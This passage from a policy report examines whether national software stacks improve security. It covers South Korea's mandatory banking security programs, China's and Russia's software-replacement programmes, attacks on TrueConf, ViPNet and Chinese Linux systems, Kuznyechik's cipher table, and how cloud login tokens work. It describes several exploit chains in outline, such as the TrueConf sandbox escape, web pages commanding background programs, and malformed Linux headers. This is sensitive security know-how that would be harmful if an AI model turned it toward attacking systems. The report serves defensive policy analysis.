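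Two agencies running the same version of PHP could still face quite different risks because of their settings alone. When PHP runs inside the Apache web server, an attacker could trigger the more general of the two flaws before any of the website's own code ran. In PHP-FPM, another common setup, the confirmed attacks went through particular code in the application.

Separately written code gives the most diversity, though less than its developers may hope. Programmers everywhere learn from similar textbooks and implement the same standards, so a back door like the one in Dual EC can appear in programs that share no code. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs cheaper to write and that people are again experimenting with writing many versions from one specification. A government might use a model to write a second version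 of a small, critical component. But if several national vendors use the same model, the mistakes it tends to make could appear in all their products. Similarly, many national AI models run on the same few open-source programs.

A second foreign supplier can also add diversity. Rosenzweig, in *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, argues that government agencies, especially those responsible for national security, should buy their communication systems from more than one provider even though this is less efficient. His consulting firm has clients with an interest in such purchases. If the second supplier is domestic, the government also reduces the risk from the supplier state, as long as it does not make that product compulsory everywhere. The two products also have to work together, because one ministry can take over another's work only if it can open the other's files. For that reason, Geer and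 colleagues tied their 50% limit to a requirement that systems follow common standards.

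## What happened when South Korea required its own security software?

For more than 20 years, South Koreans who wanted to bank online have had to install security programs made by Korean companies. At first the law required it, and later most banks did. The government wanted to protect customers from thieves, but hackers working for North Korea have repeatedly used the programs to break into Korean organisations.

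### A cipher to get round export limits

The policy began as a reasonable response to US limits on encryption exports in the 1990s. Kim, Huh and Anderson (2011) explain in *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* that browsers distributed outside the United States could use keys of only 40 bits, and later 56. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a network of ordinary computers to search in days. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In 1998 a Korean government agency developed SEED, a cipher with 128-bit keys, which have too many possible values for any computer to search. Yun, Jeong and colleagues (2025) add in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, a USENIX Security paper, that the government also hoped to protect domestic industries and promote cryptographic research.

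SEED gave Korean banks strong encryption that Washington could not weaken. But standard browsers did not support it, so banks had to give customers a plug-in, a small program that adds functions to a browser. The United States largely lifted its limits on encryption exports in 2000, which removed the original reason for the plug-in, but by then Korea had added more rules that relied on it.

The Digital Signature Act of 1999 created a national system of digital certificates, files that prove who someone is and let them sign transactions. From 2002 customers needed one for internet banking and much online shopping. Most people kept the certificate on their hard disk, and banks' web pages read it using ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that let a page in Internet Explorer run an ordinary Windows program. In 2005 the country had its first internet-banking theft, when a hacker recorded a customer's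 typing, learned the certificate's password and emptied the account. The next year regulators made banks supply more programs, including software to block typing recorders.

Korea still depended on American software. Because the plug-ins worked only in Internet Explorer, more than 90% of Koreans used that browser when Kim and colleagues were writing. When Microsoft began to phase out ActiveX in 2015, the Korean vendors had to redesign their products.

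### Did the first version work?

Kim and colleagues compared Korea's banks with two British banks and one American bank. The Korean banks had more protections, but the researchers thought these brought "at best a modest improvement". For example, the firewall ran only during a banking session, so malicious software could wait until the customer logged off and then send out what it had stolen.

The certificates were only as safe as their passwords. In a 2008 government survey of 849 people, only 1.8% kept the secret part of their certificate on a hardware device such as a smartcard, and about 63% used a password the same as or similar to one they used elsewhere. Two Chinese hackers stole 450 million won (about $386,000) from 86 accounts by recording passwords, despite the digital signatures.

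The banks also used unpublished methods for agreeing encryption keys, while outside experts had spent years analysing TLS, the standard that protects web traffic in most of the world. Kim and colleagues could not show whether Korean customers lost more or less money than others, because Korea did not publish full figures on bank fraud.

### Programs that take orders from web pages

A browser runs code from every site its user visits, including hostile ones, so it keeps each page in a sandbox that stops it from reading the user's files or recording typing in other programs. To escape, an attacker usually needs one flaw in the part of the browser that processes pages and another in the sandbox itself. Sandbox flaws are much rarer. Yun and colleagues cite counts of 196 exploits against the page-processing part and five against the sandbox in 2022.

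The Korean programs made that second flaw unnecessary. When ActiveX disappeared, the vendors replaced their plug-ins with ordinary programs that start with the computer and run in the background all the time. A visit to a bank then works like this:

1. The bank's page tries to contact the program on the customer's computer.
2. If nothing answers, the page sends the customer to a download page.
3. Once the program is there, the page sends it requests, such as to read a certificate or intercept what the customer types.
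4. The program carries them out with its own rights, outside the sandbox, and returns the result to the page.

The program does things for a web page that the browser blocks. This is safe only if the program checks which page sent each request and rejects harmful requests from any page. Many of the programs lacked even basic checks. Because they listen for requests at all times, any page open in the browser can send one, so a customer is at risk even when not on the bank's site.

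### Nineteen flaws in seven programs

Yun and colleagues studied seven programs that leading Korean banks made their customers install. Some government websites used them too. The researchers withheld the products' names at a government agency's request. They sent the programs the kinds of requests a web page would send and observed the results. They also took the compiled programs apart to find hidden functions, and used fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed data until something breaks. They found 19 flaws and traced them to four design faults.

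| Design fault | Flaws | Worst result the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|
| Programs trust web pages more than browsers do | 7 | A hostile page records what the user types in other programs |
| Vendors weaken the system that proves a website is genuine | 1 | An attacker poses as another website |
| Programs work outside the browser's sandbox | 7 | A hostile page runs its own software on the computer |
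| Programs help others to track the user | 4 | A website learns the user's legal name or hardware details |

The strangest flaw let web pages record typing through two programs meant to prevent it. The programs intercept each keystroke and encrypt it for the bank's page, but they let the page choose the encryption method, so a hostile page could request keystrokes in a form it could read. The protection was doubtful even without this flaw, since malware that can record typing can usually also control the browser.

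All seven programs weakened the way computers check websites' identities. Every computer has a list of authorities it trusts to confirm those identities, and each program added its own vendor to the list. One vendor had hidden its secret key inside the program it gave to customers. The researchers extracted the key and made a certificate for google.com that any computer with this program would accept. Only two of the seven programs removed their vendor from the list when uninstalled.

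Nine of the 19 flaws only let an attacker disable or bypass a protection, which left customers about as safe as they would have been without the program. Most of the other ten created dangers that customers would not have faced without the programs. One product collected hardware serial numbers and the network address behind a customer's VPN so that banks could spot suspicious logins. It encrypted the data for the vendor, but the vendor had left a public test page online that decrypted it for anyone.

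The study's summary states that vendors have patched all 19 flaws, but according to its detailed list, in many cases they only made the flaw harder to exploit. One vendor added a check that blocked the address in the researchers' demonstration but would have let a real attacker through. It corrected this only after a second report.

### Old versions

The Korean system was also bad at getting fixes to customers' computers. Banks and public bodies, not the vendors, distribute the programs. Yun and colleagues found nine institutions offering nine different versions of the same product, with release dates from February 2019 to August 2023. Many fixes require a bank to change its website's code. If a vendor had removed the risky keystroke option, some banks' sites would have stopped working. Unlike a national vendor that serves only the state, Korea's vendors had to persuade many institutions,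 each with its own site, to adopt fixes.

The researchers also surveyed 400 people, matched by age and sex to Korean internet users. Of the 378 who banked online, 97% had installed such programs and the rest were unsure. Of all 400, 59% said they did not understand what the programs did, and only 15% knew that they run all the time. Nobody recognised that some of the programs collect data about the computer.

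Because people are poor at remembering what they have installed, the team then checked 48 computers directly. They found nine security programs on average and 24 on one machine. On 27 of the computers, at least one program dated from 2022 or earlier. The owners were recruited through a university notice board and social networks, and 44 of them were in their twenties, so the average of nine may not hold for the whole country. But older, less technical users seem unlikely to keep their software more up to date.

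### How North Korea used the programs

The study's introduction reports that attacks through these programs compromised 61 institutions and over 10 million computers in 2023, citing a Korea Times story about a police announcement that April. The number of computers is wrong by a factor of nearly 50,000. The Korea Herald's account of the same announcement, *NK's Lazarus Group hacked 61 S. Korean media, organizations* (Ji, 2023), gives 10 million as the number of computers on which the program was installed. Lazarus, a hacking group that North Korea's main intelligence agency controls, had infected 207 computers in 61 organisations since June 2022. Chung's article, *North Korean hacking group Lazarus behind cyber attack last year*, also gives 207 and reports that the damage was minimal because the authorities noticed early. It opens with an attack that "targeted" up to 10 million users, which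 may explain how the two numbers became confused.

Lazarus could have reached 10 million computers. The group broke into Initech, the program's vendor, in April 2021 and prepared for about a year. It then put malicious code on the websites of Korean media companies. Anyone with a flawed version of the program who opened an infected page received the malware automatically. By the time of the announcement, about 80% of computers had the corrected version, leaving about two million without it.

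Lazarus returned to the same method in November 2024. *Operation SyncHole*, a report by the Russian security company Kaspersky, identifies at least six victims by February 2025, including software, finance, semiconductor and telecoms companies. The attackers infected Korean news sites and used a script to select which visitors to target. They probably got in through a flaw in Cross EX, a program that helps banks' security software work with different browsers, though Kaspersky could not establish exactly how the attack worked. In at least one case, they then spread through the victim's network using Innorix Agent, a Korean file-transfer program that some financial and official websites require.

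The infected computers had the newest version of Cross EX, so keeping it up to date did not protect users in this campaign. Kaspersky believes there were many more victims. It attributes the attacks to Lazarus mainly because of the malware. The attackers' working hours are weaker evidence because they fit a time zone that both Koreas share. Igor Kuznetsov, who runs the research team, said in Kaspersky (2025) that such regional helper programs are "often easier targets for attackers than modern browsers themselves".

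The 2016 breach of Cyber Command, the South Korean military's cyber unit, is weaker evidence about national software. Park, Park and James (2017), in *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise*, trace it to a contractor who connected the military's internal network to an outside one while building a data centre in 2014 and never removed the connection. Malicious code entered through it in August 2016. Investigators found traces of the code on servers that relay antivirus software and on 3,200 computers, including the defence minister's. Of those computers, 700 were on the internal network. The intruders took confidential documents.

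The government blamed North Korea, but Park and colleagues consider the published evidence weak. It consisted of a Chinese network address, a Korean keyboard setting and a resemblance to earlier malware, much of which another attacker could imitate. Whoever was responsible, foreign antivirus software would have been just as exposed on two networks that somebody had joined by mistake. ETNews' *탈탈 털린 은행권, 계정·접근관리 대수술* (2026) reports that the hackers behind the Korean bank breaches of autumn 2026 also exploited an ordinary weakness, loose access rights on systems for staff, loan agents and contractors, rather than the programs on customers' computers.

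### Origin, compulsion or design?

Korea's programs were domestic, compulsory and badly designed at once, so we cannot measure from one country's history how much each trait contributed. We can still ask what would have changed without one of them.

A better design would have made the biggest difference. The attacks that began in 2022 and 2024 went through programs that wait in the background for requests from web pages. A bank that relied on the browser's own functions would not need such a program. Browsers now support strong encryption and WebAuthn, a standard that lets people log in with a hardware key or their phone. Foreign software with a similar weakness has been attacked too. In 2021 attackers used Kaseya VSA, an American tool for managing computers remotely, to spread ransomware to thousands of businesses.

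Requiring the software helped the hackers less than one might expect. In the survey by Yun and colleagues, 52% of respondents said they would not have used the programs given a choice. Lazarus needed only one vulnerable computer in each organisation. If installations had fallen by half, the chance that nobody in an office of 20 people had the vulnerable program would still have been about one in a million.

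The requirement probably did more harm by removing the pressure on vendors to improve. They sold to banks, whose customers could not refuse the software, so a careless vendor had little to lose. The Chinese government, by contrast, withdrew its order to install a web filter called Green Dam in 2009, after people found security flaws in it and before every bank's website depended on it.

The programs' national origin mattered mainly through its side effects. The national cipher required a plug-in, and because hardly anyone abroad used the products, foreign researchers paid them little attention. North Korea paid them plenty, and Kaspersky describes exploiting software made only in South Korea as a key part of Lazarus's strategy. This fits the earlier argument that defenders abandon a small product sooner than its most determined attacker does. However, the study did not test comparable foreign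 programs, so it cannot show that Korean ones had more flaws.

SEED, South Korea's own cipher, seems to have held up well. None of the 19 flaws is a weakness in SEED, and its specification is public, unlike the banks' methods for agreeing keys. A state that wants its own technology might do better with a small component that outsiders can examine and foreign products can adopt than with a program that works only domestically. Even so, Korea was due to start accepting AES, the international standard cipher, in 2026, according to a news report cited by Yun and colleagues.

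### Why did the banks keep them?

The legal duty to install the programs ended in 2015, partly because foreigners could not get the certificates they needed for Korean internet banking. The certificates lost their special legal status in December 2020. Yet when Yun and colleagues checked 17 leading banks, 13 told customers they had to install the software, and 11 refused logins without it.

Cost is the most likely reason the banks kept the programs. They had built their websites around the software, and replacing it would have meant rewriting systems that worked. A bank that dropped the software would also have risked being blamed for the next theft, without the defense that it had done what every other bank did. Many customers also approved of the programs. In the 2025 study, 44% rated them somewhat or very helpful, although most people did not know what they did. Kim and colleagues found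 in 2010 that 14 of the 24 people who preferred Korean banks to foreign ones did so mainly because they felt more secure.

Park and colleagues suggest a less innocent reason: the system was very useful to the police and intelligence services, which would lose direct access in a free market for security. They offer no evidence for this, and it would not explain why private banks carried on after the law changed.

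Kim and colleagues had recommended that regulators require banks to keep customers from losing money to fraud, and let the banks choose the method. A bank that had to refund every theft would want to know whether its software prevented any. Korea's regulators have moved in that direction only slowly. Park (2026) reports in *Fighting AI with AI* that in November 2026 they announced they would phase out another prescribed method, a 2013 rule that financial firms must keep their internal networks separate from the outside. Experts warned that relaxing the rule before other safeguards were ready could create new vulnerabilities.

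In October 2026 a member of parliament, Son Myung-soo, told a hearing that nine of the country's 19 banks still required customers to install security programs on their computers, according to *은행 보안 프로그램이 해킹 통로* (임, 2026). That may be a decline from 11 of 17, but the two counts cover different groups of banks. Son also mentioned ten reported flaws in one widely used program and 22 on servers connected with another at a bank that hackers had recently broken into. Nobody has shown that these flaws caused the breach. The head of the financial regulator, Lee Chan-jin, promised to discuss improvements with other agencies.

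Other reforms aim to find flaws in the software rather than remove it. Asia Business Daily's *Financial Security Institute Launches 2026 Financial Sector Software Vulnerability Reporting Reward Program* (2026) describes rewards for people who report flaws in financial software, including software given to customers. In February, a government committee on AI strategy published *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), a plan for reporting, fixing and disclosing flaws. The plan criticised the existing system for relying on one-off checks. *대형 금융사 보안 취약 점검 연 2회 확대⋯이달부터 조기 시행* (도, 2026) reports that new rules will make large financial firms check their systems twice a year instead of once. These measures would probably have caught some of the 19 flaws earlier.

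Even if all nine banks dropped the requirement, the old copies would stay on people's computers and keep listening for connections. About a fifth of survey respondents had never uninstalled such a program, and most of the others had used methods that leave the vendor on the computer's list of trusted authorities. Only 10.5% had used a method that could remove everything. To undo the policy, the state or the banks would also have to clean up millions of private computers, perhaps with a free removal tool.

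## What have China's and Russia's replacement programmes shown?

China and Russia have set out to replace most of the software in their state bodies and critical industries, including the operating system, whereas South Korea made its citizens install only a few domestic programs. The Chinese and Russian programmes are the largest test so far of the idea that a national stack lowers the risk from the supplier state but may raise the risk from outside attackers. Neither government publishes much about the results, so the best evidence comes from security companies that investigated break-ins.

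### Aims and deadlines

Russia had postponed its programme before the war in Ukraine made it urgent. Clifford Chance's *Postponement of transition of critical infrastructure to Russian software and hardware* (2020) describes drafts that moved two deadlines for operators of critical infrastructure, one from January 2021 to January 2024 and the other from January 2022 to January 2025. On 30 March 2022, five weeks after the full-scale invasion, President Putin signed Decree 166, which was meant to make that infrastructure independent of foreign technology. State bodies and critical facilities had to stop using foreign operating systems and programs by 1 January 2025 and foreign databases a year later. Supply was shrinking anyway because the EU restricted sales of software and IT services to Russia in two of its sanctions packages, as B1's *Software localization drivers* (2024) notes.

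Most operators missed the deadline. www1.ru's *Russian State-Owned Companies Struggle to Comply with Presidential Decree* (2024) cites estimates that only 15–20% of critical infrastructure operators would switch in time, and that operators had not replaced 40% of their foreign software and security tools. From 1 September 2025, a new law requires the most important facilities to use programs from an official register of Russian software. But ministries were still deciding that month which types of facility to cover, according to www1.ru (2025), and in October the government had not yet adopted rules for the transition, according to B1's *Changes in the regulation of the security of critical information infrastructure (CII)* (2025).

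www1.ru's *Russian Companies Must Switch to Domestic Software by 2028* (2025) gives the new deadline as 1 January 2028, with extensions possible until December 2030. A day earlier www1.ru (2025) had given it as 1 November 2028. The digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, wants annual fines based on turnover, so that large companies cannot wait in the hope that no adequate Russian product appears. The existing maximum fine of 500,000 roubles would hardly worry a large bank. Since March 2026 the law has also offered companies a way to count software they wrote for their own use. That should help firms with good programmers, though hardly anyone outside the company will look for flaws in such programs.

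China calls its programme *xinchuang*, short for a phrase meaning "innovation in applying information technology". Its best-known order is Document 79, issued in 2022. *China Intensifies Push to 'Delete America' From Its Technology* (Lin, 2024), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the order requires state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027. Officials showed it to senior executives but did not let them make copies. The public version, which CSET translated, stresses innovation inside state companies and does not mention removing foreign software. The evidence for the 2027 deadline therefore comes from the newspaper's sources.

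Part of the Chinese programme is public. Since December 2023 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Centre has published lists of approved processors and operating systems for state buyers. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, cite research that places the centre inside the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service. The centre that approves these products therefore seems to belong to a service that also collects software flaws for spying.

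### What are the new systems made of?

| System | Maker | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Kylin (China) | KylinSoft, a state-controlled company | Linux, though early versions used the American system FreeBSD |
| UOS (China) | UnionTech | Linux, with much code from Debian |
| HarmonyOS (China) | Huawei | Huawei's own kernel, without Android code since 2024 |
| Astra Linux (Russia) | Astra Group | Debian, with added controls on access to secret files |

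Three of the four systems are versions of Linux and inherit its flaws. Astra's additions protect confidentiality by labelling files and programs by secrecy level and stopping a program that handles secret files from writing to less secret ones. HarmonyOS shares the least code with foreign systems and so adds the most diversity, but Huawei has to find most of its flaws without the Linux community's help. Huawei brought it to personal computers only in 2025, so it has little security record there.

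Most of the published attacks on Russian and Chinese national products went through programs that run on these systems: a conferencing tool, a network-security suite and software for managing office computers.

### TrueConf and the attackers who studied it

TrueConf is a Russian video-conferencing program that organisations can run on their own servers, even without an internet connection. Check Point Research's *Operation TrueChaos* (2026) reports that TrueConf has more than 100,000 customer organisations worldwide. The Russian security company Positive Technologies counted over 7,000 TrueConf servers in Russia, according to *About Remote Code Execution* (2025). An agency that switches to TrueConf from an American service no longer sends its meetings through a company that the US government can give orders to.

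In 2025 Nikita Petrov, a researcher at Positive Technologies, found three flaws in TrueConf's server. Together they let an outsider reach the administrators' pages without logging in, read any file and run commands. TrueConf released fixes on 27 August. By mid-September a group known as PhantomCore or Head Mare was using the flaws against Russian organisations, although nobody had published a working attack. The Hacker News (2026) describes the group as pro-Ukrainian hacktivists and quotes Positive Technologies' finding that it "actively searches for vulnerabilities in domestic software".

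Defenders found these flaws first, but the attacks still succeeded because customers had not installed the fixes by the time attackers worked out how to exploit the flaws. TrueConf's customers run their own servers and choose when to update them.

The group came back with two new flaws in 2026. Kaspersky, which detected the attack in July, describes how it worked:

1. The attackers connect to a port that the server leaves open by default, which requires no password.
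2. They send the server a script, which it runs in a sandbox.
3. A flaw in the sandbox lets the script escape and run with the highest rights on the machine.
4. The attackers replace the installer for TrueConf's client program, which the server offers to people who join meetings, with a copy that also installs a back door.

TrueConf had fixed both flaws on 18 June. Two months later, Safe-Surf's *Эксплуатация уязвимостей TrueConf Server APT-группировкой PhantomCore* (2026) still rated the threat critical. It reported numerous attacks on companies and state bodies over the past year through outdated versions of the server. The infected installer also endangers organisations that do not use TrueConf, since their staff may download it to join a partner's meeting.

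In early 2026 Check Point found a more basic fault in TrueConf's client program, which did not check that updates offered by its server came from TrueConf. Attackers who controlled a server at a government IT department in South-East Asia used it to offer a malicious update to dozens of public bodies. Check Point links them to China with moderate confidence. TrueConf fixed the updater in March, but the fix cannot protect people whose first copy of the program comes from a hijacked server.

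The M.E.Doc attackers in Ukraine had to break into the vendor, but attackers targeting TrueConf users could break into a customer's server instead, because each server distributed updates to its own users. Hosting the server locally kept calls away from a foreign cloud operator, but it left the safety of every client program to thousands of local administrators. The infected installers Kaspersky found had no valid vendor signature, so checking for one would have stopped them.

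### ViPNet as a hiding place

The evidence about ViPNet, a Russian suite for building encrypted networks, is more mixed. In April 2025 investigators found a back door in archives laid out like ViPNet updates, according to Kaspersky's *Russian organizations targeted by backdoor masquerading as secure networking software updates*. An instruction in the archive made ViPNet's update service start a legitimate program, which then ran the attackers' file in place of the one it expected. The attackers targeted large organisations in government, finance and industry. ViPNet's developer confirmed attacks on some users and issued security updates.

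Kaspersky (2026) found another campaign, active since at least May 2026, against government bodies and companies in energy, transport and other sectors. The attackers put a malicious file in the folder of ViPNet's updater, which starts with Windows and loads the file as if it were its own. Writing to that folder normally takes administrator rights, so the attackers had probably got in some other way and used the updater to keep their access. One of their tools also erased entries from ViPNet's logs.

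This is weaker evidence against national software than the TrueConf attacks are, because attackers misuse foreign programs in the same way. In South-East Asia, Check Point saw them do it with a tool that comes with Windows. Kaspersky linked the 2026 campaign to a Chinese-speaking group, but with low confidence, because someone could have planted either of the clues, which were an unused reference to a Chinese news site and the address of a Chinese download server.

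Both ViPNet campaigns ran on Windows, as did the TrueConf attack of July 2026, though the attackers also had tools for Linux. Years after Decree 166, important Russian organisations were evidently still running domestic applications on an American operating system. One of the back doors in the TrueConf attack also relied on an American service, receiving its commands through Microsoft's OneDrive.

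### Malware that runs only on Chinese systems

Obscurity protected China's new systems only briefly. The Chinese security company QiAnXin first reported attacks on them in 2022, when they were still rare but often held sensitive government files. The attackers belonged to OceanLotus, a hacking group that Western security companies link to Vietnam, and several other groups followed.

OceanLotus has since written a spying program for the Chinese systems. A Linux program file has bytes near its start that describe its format, and the group set three of these to zero. Ordinary Linux rejects the file as faulty, but the Chinese systems run it, so an analyst who tested it on a standard Linux machine would see nothing happen. Whoever built it had to study how the Chinese systems differ from ordinary Linux.

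Other attacks needed no special knowledge. Government machines usually come with Java and Python installed, so the group e-mailed Java programs named like official documents. In mid-2025 it sent e-books that exploited a flaw in Atril, an open-source document viewer. The flaw had been public since January 2024, so some Chinese machines were still vulnerable about a year and a half later.

QiAnXin also describes what it believes to be the first known supply-chain attack on China's domestic systems, meaning one that reaches victims through a supplier or shared service they trust. OceanLotus got into an organisation's internal network by e-mail, then tried and failed to guess the password of the server that managed security on the organisation's computers. Nearly a month later the group apparently got in with a zero-day and sent malicious update scripts to both Chinese and Windows machines. QiAnXin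 dates such an attack to the first half of 2025 and thinks the group wanted to learn about China's trade policy. An earlier QiAnXin report described OceanLotus using zero-days in software for managing office computers to push out harmful updates.

The mix of old and new systems did cause the attackers some trouble. They could not tell which offices had moved, so they sent messages to many addresses and used hidden probes to find out. Defenders will lose that advantage once every office has moved.

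QiAnXin sells protection for these machines and recommends an upgrade of its own product in its report, so it has good reason to stress the danger. It does not reveal how many offices the group broke into. Kaspersky and Positive Technologies also sell security products in the markets they describe. Their accounts of how an attack worked are easier to trust than their impressions of how common attacks are, because other specialists can check the malicious files they list. There is also independent confirmation for TrueConf. In August 2026 the US government added two TrueConf flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *TrueConf security advisory (AV26-835)* (2026), and the affected versions match those that Kaspersky named.

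### Do more reported flaws mean worse software?

Attackers used six flaws in TrueConf within about a year, and the public knows about all six because researchers at several companies took the program apart or investigated attacks on it. A long list of published flaws may therefore reflect close scrutiny rather than poor security. If two programs each contain 100 flaws, and researchers find 30 in one and 3 in the other, the first is safer once the vendors have fixed what was found. A national product with almost no published flaws may have so few because nobody has looked for them.

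Counts of software flaws also depend on what a government lets people publish. In September 2021 China began requiring companies that do business there to report software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. Afterwards the country's public flaw database published fewer entries, and its reports on industrial control systems almost stopped in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso think the database was probably waiting for vendors to release fixes, so the drop doesn't show that Chinese software improved.

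Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 companies that supply flaws to a separate database run by the MSS. Together, the companies employ at least 1,190 people to look for flaws and submit at least 1,955 a year, of which at least 141 are critical. The count covers products from any country, so it can't be used to judge the security of Kylin or UOS, but it suggests that China has enough skilled people to test its own software thoroughly.

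### The state gets the report early

Under the 2021 rule, the state will usually learn of a flaw before a fix exists, though not necessarily before the vendor does. The industry ministry shares reports with the police ministry and with China's national computer emergency team. Cary and Del Rosso found that the emergency team's partners include a regional office of the MSS and a contractor that works for the military. Anyone who wants to publish a flaw before there is a fix must first assess it jointly with the vendor and report to both ministries, according to a summary by the law firm Han Kun.

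If the MSS learns of a flaw in Windows before Microsoft has fixed it, it could use the flaw in attacks, and Microsoft thought the rule had probably contributed to a rise in zero-day attacks from China. The MSS has more reason to get flaws in Kylin and UOS fixed, because Chinese ministries run both systems and leaving the flaws open would endanger its own government. The rule may therefore help to protect the national stack, provided the state passes on what it learns and nobody steals its collection of unfixed flaws.

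It could also discourage the people who find flaws. In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a component used in a vast number of programs worldwide, and followed normal good practice by privately telling the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry then suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because it had not told the ministry quickly enough. Scott, Brackett and colleagues (2022), in *Dragon tails*, looked for a wider effect in public records of who had reported flaws in commercial and open-source products. They found an effect, but it was smaller and less consistent than they had expected. But their data covered only about the first year, and such records show little about domestic Chinese products.

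### What happens to repairs when countries part ways?

The rule has led Microsoft to give some security companies less warning of flaws in its software. Microsoft shares details of flaws before its monthly updates fix them, so that security companies can prepare protection for customers who update late. In July 2025 it cut back this help for companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. At the time it was investigating whether a leak from the programme had led to a series of attacks on its SharePoint software, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Under its current terms, these companies get general information, without sample attack code, six hours before the updates. Others can get details 24 hours ahead, and trusted partners five days ahead.

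That mostly harms Chinese organisations that still use Windows, because their security companies now have hours to do what used to take days. It gives those organisations another reason to switch, but does not help Kylin's users, who never depended on these warnings. A country halfway through a replacement programme can therefore be worse off than before it started, because it gets less help protecting the old system and doesn't yet have enough defenders for the new one.

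Russia's problem lies in the shared code. On 18 October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, removed several people from the list of maintainers, who each decide which changes to accept in one part of the kernel. He cited "various compliance requirements". The Insider's *11 Russians removed from Linux kernel software development project* reports that the Russian site OpenNET counted 11 removals. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, confirmed that sanctions were the reason, according to The Insider's *I’m Finnish. Did you think I'd be supporting Russian aggression?*. Another maintainer, James Bottomley, then published the legal advice, which It's FOSS reprints. Under that advice, people whose employers are under US sanctions cannot be listed as maintainers, and others may work with them only under restrictions. Those removed can return if they document that the rule does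 not apply to them.

Astra can still download every new version of Linux and every fix, but Russian developers have lost influence over the project. If Astra's engineers find a flaw, the sanctions on their employer make it harder to get their fix into the common version, and they may have to keep it in their own copy and reapply it to each new release. After some years, Astra's version could diverge from the original, and each outside fix would take more work to adapt. This extra work will probably grow slowly, and it will fall on a small group of skilled people whom Russia also needs for other work.

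### A cipher with an unexplained table

China and Russia have also replaced international ciphers with their own. Russia's main cipher since 2015 has been Kuznyechik. In each round, it replaces every byte with another from a fixed table of 256 entries. The table stops an eavesdropper from reducing the cipher to simple equations, so its origin matters, as does the origin of the two points in Dual EC.

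The table's designers indicated that they had found it by random search. In 2016 the cryptographers Alex Biryukov, Léo Perrin and Aleksei Udovenko showed that it had a hidden structure, and in 2019 Perrin found a simpler description of that structure. A basic algebraic rule splits the 255 non-zero bytes into 17 groups of 15, and the table maps 16 of these groups onto other, equally regular groups. There are about 2¹⁶⁸⁴ possible tables, and fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ have this structure. A random search would practically never find one of them, so somebody almost certainly chose the structure deliberately.

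Structure is not a flaw in itself. The table in AES, the international standard cipher, is also highly regular, but its designers explained how they made it and why. Kuznyechik's designers have not convincingly explained their choice. Still, no one has published an attack on Kuznyechik that uses the structure, Perrin looked for one without success, and no known secret number could give the designers an advantage, as d could in Dual EC. Russia would have the most to lose if the structure hid a weakness that a foreign intelligence service could find. Foreigners discovered the structure only because Russia published the cipher and wanted other countries to accept it, so Russia would not have had this warning if it had kept the cipher secret.

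*A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (Bouke, 2026) describes China's separate track for ciphers meant to withstand quantum computers. Bouke points out that the two main American standards for such ciphers rest on the same family of mathematical problems, so one discovery could weaken both. A Chinese alternative built on different mathematics would add diversity, as long as outsiders can study it as freely as they studied Russia's Kuznyechik cipher.

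### Harder to cut off, harder to spy on?

Huawei faced a real cut-off in May 2019, when the United States restricted exports to the company and Google stopped supplying its services for new Huawei phones. Huawei presented HarmonyOS that August, but its phones kept using Android's open-source code for years, and it released a version without that code only in 2024. The company survived, but it needed five years, a very large engineering staff and Android's code to rely on in the meantime. Few states could match that effort, but most could prepare an open-source system to fall back on.

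Russia's experience is harder to interpret. Microsoft and many other Western suppliers stopped new sales there in March 2022, and the country's public services carried on. Most operators had still not replaced their foreign software almost three years later, so these services must have relied largely on copies that were already installed, which grow less safe without updates. A Linux-based operating system with domestic update servers does protect China and Russia against this kind of pressure. China faces a harder version of the same problem in trying to make its own AI chips.

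There is less evidence about spying through suppliers. Home-made products put ministries beyond the reach of American orders to vendors, but how much this helps depends on how often American agencies used such orders against Chinese and Russian customers, which they keep secret. Public reports describe attacks by pro-Ukrainian hackers, OceanLotus and groups that may be Chinese, none of which had legal power over the vendors they exploited. Western intelligence services may have broken into the same products without anyone noticing or publishing it.

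There is also no comparison group. Russia is at war, and its ministries would attract skilled attackers whatever they used for video calls. Foreign products on customers' own servers did badly too, as the 2025 attacks on SharePoint show. Nobody has published the figures needed to show that TrueConf is less secure than its American rivals, which are the shares of each product's servers that similar attackers broke into.

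The comparison matters especially to countries that buy Russian and Chinese products instead of making their own. The South-East Asian government whose TrueConf server sent malware to its own agencies had avoided an American cloud service, but Russia had become its supplier state and it had not gained a national vendor.

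## Are sovereign clouds harder to break into than global ones?

TrueConf's customers ran their own servers, and some left known flaws unpatched long after the vendor had released fixes. A cloud provider can install fixes for all its customers at once, using specialists a single ministry could not hire. But an intruder who gets past the provider can reach many customers. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, writes in *Recommendations on hosting sensitive IS in the cloud* that attackers treat clouds as ideal targets because they concentrate so much data and share administration systems. A sovereign cloud can be just as concentrated, so its security depends heavily on who holds its keys and how well they guard them.

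### How a cloud keeps its customers apart

Cloud providers rarely give each customer a separate computer. A program called a hypervisor divides each physical machine into several virtual ones and stops customers from reading one another's memory. CERT-FR (2025), the French government's computer emergency team, distinguishes the public cloud, which all customers share, from the private cloud, which reserves processors, network and storage for one customer.

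An attacker who breaks through a hypervisor usually reaches only the customers on that machine. The identity system, which decides who each user is, offers far more. Logging in to cloud e-mail works roughly like this:

1. The user proves who they are to the identity system, for example with a password and a code from a phone.
2. The identity system writes a token, a short file that names the user and states when the permission expires, and signs it with a secret key.
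3. The user's browser presents the token to the mail service.
4. The mail service checks the signature with a matching public key and opens the mailbox.

The mail service never sees the password, so anyone who has the secret signing key can write a valid token for any user the key covers, however strong that user's password is.

### The key that opened many governments' mail

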